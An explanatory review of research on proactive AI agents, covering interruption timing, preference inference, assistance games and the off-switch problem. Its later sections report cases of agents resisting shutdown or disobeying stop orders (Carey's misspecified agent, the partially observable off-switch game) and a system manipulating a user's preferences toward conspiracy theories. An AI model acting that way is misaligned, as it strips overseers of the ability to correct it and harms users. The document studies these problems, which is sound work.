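An argues that two groups of researchers have worked on this problem "almost without citing each other". From 1999 to 2017, researchers on interruptibility carefully worked out the burden an interruption places on people, but their software could do little once it had interrupted. Researchers on proactive agents have had capable software since 2024, but An thinks they have rediscovered that burden only in pieces. For example, one paper counts false alarms and another measures mental effort.

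The phrase "almost without citing each other" is too strong a description of research on timing in 2026. Wang and colleagues cite Horvitz's 1999 paper as the origin of their question. Hamid and colleagues review research on interruptions at task boundaries, the subject of Iqbal and Bailey's experiments. Bui and Evangelopoulos base their whole proposal on Horvitz's principles and also cite the Japanese work on phone notifications. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), whose paper on proactive help with step-by-step tasks is on Horvitz's website, argue that better measures of timing are critical.

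The description fits papers about complete systems better. Yang and colleagues cite Lumière, but only as an early example of modeling user intent. They chose ProAgent's settings to balance missed opportunities against false detections, without estimating how much harm an unwanted message does.

The agent in *PRISM* (2026) acts only when the estimated probability that the user will accept its help exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad false alarms and missed help are. This is very similar to Horvitz's older rule, except that it uses the probability that the user will accept help instead of the probability that the user wants it. In tests, PRISM produced fewer false alarms than simpler methods while catching the same share of moments when help was useful.

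An's complaint is more persuasive as a point about measurement than about citation. Several papers that cite the older work do not measure how much harm an interruption does. Wang and colleagues' benchmark counts a message that arrives one turn too early the same as one that derails the discussion. Bui and Evangelopoulos include the harm of interruption in their formula but present no measurements. Hamid and colleagues did ask people how interrupted they felt, though such a rating is hard to weigh against the value of a message. Iqbal and Bailey, by contrast, reported that a badly timed interruption delayed people's return to work by several seconds.

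When the harm of an interruption is measured in minutes or seconds, an agent can compare it with the benefit of its message. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on a program's overall design. If a useful message saves a programmer 30 minutes and recovering from any message takes 10 minutes, interrupting is worthwhile when the message has more than a one in three chance of being useful. If recovery takes 40 minutes, the agent should wait even if the message is certain to be useful.

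### What language models change

Language models partly answer Dourish's objection that designers can't list in advance everything that matters. ProAgent needed no hand-written rule about people who linger over headphones. A model that can read messages may also find evidence of intent that no motion sensor or microphone could provide. The manager who was waiting for a call from her daughter's school might have received an email from the school that morning, and an agent with access to her email could let the call through.

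Users' messages still leave out much of what an agent needs to know. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that what an agent should bring up depends on what its user already knows, is unsure about or has not yet put into words, and that agents which ignore this will overreach. Passengers who could see the pedestrian gained little from an announcement except reassurance, and the car could not have learned from their email whether they wanted it.

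Language models also make an agent's actions much easier to explain and correct. The man whose Nest learned from his daughter's visit could have told a language-model agent in one sentence that she was a guest, if he had noticed what it had learned. The agent could also have asked him whether the new temperature was only for that week. But questions take people's attention, and the agent won't ask when it is confident in a wrong guess.

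The number of possible actions has grown most of all, and so has the number of possible mistakes. The Office Assistant became notorious largely for one unwanted offer, to help with a letter. Suppose a personal agent can make 50 kinds of offer, about groceries, bills, travel and so on, and makes one unwanted offer of each kind a month. Its user will get more than one unwanted offer a day on average, even though each feature would look very reliable if its designers tested it alone. Any limit on interruptions therefore has to apply to the agent as a whole, and the agent has to choose among its offers for the few occasions when interrupting someone is worthwhile.

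## What behaviour can tell an agent about preferences

An agent that can make dozens of offers needs to know what its user prefers, and much of its evidence comes from what the user does. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and software learns behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person seems to be maximizing.

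That step requires an assumption about how well people choose. The simplest is that they always do what is best for them. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption allows for mistakes. It makes the probability of each choice proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the choice's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If $\beta$ is zero, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never make a mistake. In between, they make mistakes at random, and small ones more often than large ones.

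### A light left on

Suppose that an agent controls the lights in a home and notices that someone leaves the hall light on every night. There are at least three possible reasons:

| Reason | What the person wants | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| They like having it on | Light on | Leave it on |
| They forget about it | Light off | Turn it off |
| They don't know where the switch is | Light off | Turn it off or show them the switch |

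The agent could experiment by turning the light off. Someone who likes it on may turn it back on, while someone who had forgotten to turn it off will not. But a guest who likes the light on and can't find the switch will also leave it off. To infer what the person wants from the experiment, the agent has to assume something about what they know.

Watching for longer may not help either. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that a person wants the light on, and assumes that everyone has a 90% chance each night of leaving the light the way they want it. After five nights with the light on, it will calculate odds of about 59,000 to 1 that the person wants it on. But if one in ten of the people who want it off forget to turn it off on 90% of nights, the odds are only about 10 to 1, and they stay there however many more nights the light is on.

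*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically that this weakness is general. Very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

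Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually favor the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
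- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must contain. A sensible explanation also has to specify details such as how forgetful the person is and when.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that is nearly as short. One explanation might be that a person wants the light off but sometimes forgets to turn it off. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a person who wants the light on but acts as if they wanted it off. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment can show which is correct.

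The claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that describing human biases takes a lot of detail and that nobody has found a simple method for separating people's goals from their mistakes. But the problem of the reversed explanation would remain even if the conjecture were false.

They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A system can therefore still learn from behavior, but part of what it concludes about its users comes from its designers. The Nest thermostat that learned a visitor's preferred temperature relied on its designers' assumption that people turn the dial to show what they usually want.

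Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, a person could plausibly forget a light, because checking every switch takes effort and a light wastes little electricity. It is implausible that they always do the opposite of what they want, since that takes as much thought as doing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. The assumption can't show whether this person forgot the light, but it rules out the absurd explanations and leaves ones that further evidence might tell apart.

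### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with a robot that watches someone and adopts their reward function. A robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should not want coffee itself. And someone who knows a robot is learning from them can often teach it more by acting differently than they would alone.

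Their alternative is now called an assistance game. The person and the robot both score points according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Both therefore benefit when the person teaches the robot about it.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, and the robot initially considers every strength of preference equally likely. If the person chose as if working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a fairly strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

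A robot that doesn't expect to be taught can be impossible to correct in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one move left. Putting a block on the side is the only correct move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two correct moves for the other shape. If the robot assumes that people simply work efficiently, this move doubles the odds it gives to the right shape. A robot that was more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will still think that shape more likely, and will finish it whatever the person does.

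Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made the other move, so a block on the side shows which shape the person wants. Critics worry that people may not be signaling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the approach makes the robot easier to steer even if its model of people is inaccurate. Some Nest owners did try to teach their thermostats, but the software had no way to recognize this.

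Assistance games are very hard to solve exactly, and most early work considered only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant for Minecraft, where the goal could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. The assistant completed about 27% of each structure while working with a simulated human, though it had not seen the structures in training.

### What asking is worth

An agent can also learn what someone wants by proposing an action and seeing whether they stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze an agent with three choices. It can act immediately, propose the action and wait for the person to allow or block it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether the action is good.

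Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A well-informed person would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The agent should therefore ask if the question takes less than 0.4 worth of the person's time and attention. If it can't ask, it should act, because 0.8 is above Horvitz's action threshold of 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, for these values.

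More generally, if $U$ is the value of the action, the gain from asking a well-informed person is

$$\Delta=\min\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\,\}$$

The first term is what asking gains over doing nothing, here 0.8, and the second is what it gains over acting immediately, here 0.4. Neither can be negative. An agent that is unsure what the person wants, and trusts the person to choose well, therefore has no reason to disable its off switch. The table shows how quickly the gain can disappear:

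| Situation | Value of acting | Value of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person always answers correctly | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The person answers wrongly 10% of the time | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| The person answers wrongly a third of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The person approves everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The agent believes the action is 99% likely to be good | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

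The second and third rows assume that the person is as likely to allow a bad action as to block a good one. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, it stops being worthwhile once the person is wrong a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The last row shows what an overconfident agent would calculate. If asking a question leaves the person worse off by 0.05, this agent will act without asking. If the action is really only 80% likely to be good, skipping the question leaves the person worse off by 0.35 on average. Making the agent doubt everything doesn't solve this, because it then can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this drawback grows with the number of actions available, so it would be especially serious for a general-purpose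 assistant.

Other researchers have relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the agent should do whatever it believes and however the human errs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon find that even when people reason imperfectly, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

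The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that the best strategy can then include avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, someone might block the purchase of a second plane ticket because they haven't heard that their first flight is canceled. The agent could tell them, and better communication never makes the best achievable result worse, but Garber and colleagues found that a limited amount of it can lead the agent to defer less often.

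### An agent that is certain of the wrong thing

An agent that is uncertain about what people want may still be certain of something else that is false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows what the risky action is worth and can order the agent to shut down. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the agent scores the −50 outcome as +54.

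The agent with the error is still unsure which outcome the person faces, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it has no reason to obey an order to stop. The harmful case occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative, and the person would be better off without the agent.

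*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) notes that a robot will not obey even its first order if none of the preferences in its model would make that order sensible. For instance, a heating agent that models only human comfort and the price of gas could not account for an owner's order to keep an empty house at 25°C for seedlings.

Carey's partial remedy is a stop command that works regardless of what the agent calculates. The person can then tell the agent to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. This fails if the agent can avoid situations where the command works. Still, checking one small piece of code is much easier than checking an agent's entire model of human preferences. When Nest remotely disabled the waving feature on its smoke alarm, the shutdown had the same advantage, since it didn't depend on the alarm interpreting anyone's movements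 correctly.

### Preferences that an agent can change

The discussion so far has treated the person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers preferences that change. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what she wanted each time and still not know which request to follow.

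An agent can also cause a person's preferences to change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three chances to show him such material.

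Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he had already believed in conspiracy theories, an agent following the same rule would keep showing them to him and might stop him from ever changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All eight either allowed some undesirable influence or were so cautious that the agent would often do nothing.

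Influence can also be welcome. The health program WalkToJoy, for example, is meant to make people enjoy walking more. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence, so a designer has to judge which it is. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects to measuring success by satisfied preferences, because a system can score well by changing what people want.

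Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose past or future wishes should prevail. Their optimism is reasonable for an assistant whose user can see what it is doing, but less so for a system that influences someone gradually over months, since the user may approve of each step.

### Whether preferences are the right target

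Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant, even one that infers them perfectly. People form preferences from their values and reasons, which don't always settle a choice. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a rich country without political freedom, may not consider either option better, but an agent that assigns each option a score will still rank them.

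They propose training assistants to meet a standard of good assistance. A good assistant would know that it may be wrong about what someone wants, and would help with hard choices by providing information instead of deciding. It would let people's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Alice's assistant might remind her of her earlier request and then let her choose.

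The objection matters much less for simple systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They also acknowledge that a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, so their proposal doesn't remove the problem of inference. People will disagree about what good assistance is, and they think society must settle that collectively.

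### What language models infer about their users

Language models can draw on far more varied evidence than a thermostat. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant that continually takes screenshots of its user's computer and turns them into statements about the user's preferences and intentions, each with a level of confidence. These statements can be intrusive. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what people tell a chatbot, combined with other information, may reveal things they don't expect.

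More evidence doesn't always lead to better predictions. *APeB* (2026) tested whether models can pick the item that a particular user would choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the right item first 23.8% of the time without the user's history and 24.7% with six relevant past records. A more refined request with no history raised the score to 33.4%, about ten times the gain from the records. The histories did contain useful information, because a smaller model trained for the task improved substantially with them.

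The agent in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) gives more weight to what users have explicitly said than to patterns in their behavior. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said designers would need.

An agent can also ask users what they want. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that treats each conversation as an assistance game. The agent lists several guesses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates how the user might answer a question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also bases its approach on the value of an answer, and traces the idea to Horvitz's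 principles.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their agent on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but asked one-eleventh as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could correct its answers afterward.

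Ordinary language models are worse at deciding when to ask. In the question-answering test, reasoning models generally asked less when they had more time to reason, apparently because they spent that time composing an answer. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models to ask for clarification when unsure which object someone meant. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognize their own uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more when their estimates were more spread out, but those estimates predicted their mistakes too poorly to trigger questions reliably. Such a model can easily end up in the last row of the off-switch table, where asking seems worth almost nothing.

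Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method makes the comparison explicit, but it still relies on a language model to estimate how likely each guess is. Language models also simulated the users in their experiments, and the researchers list tests with real people as an important next step.
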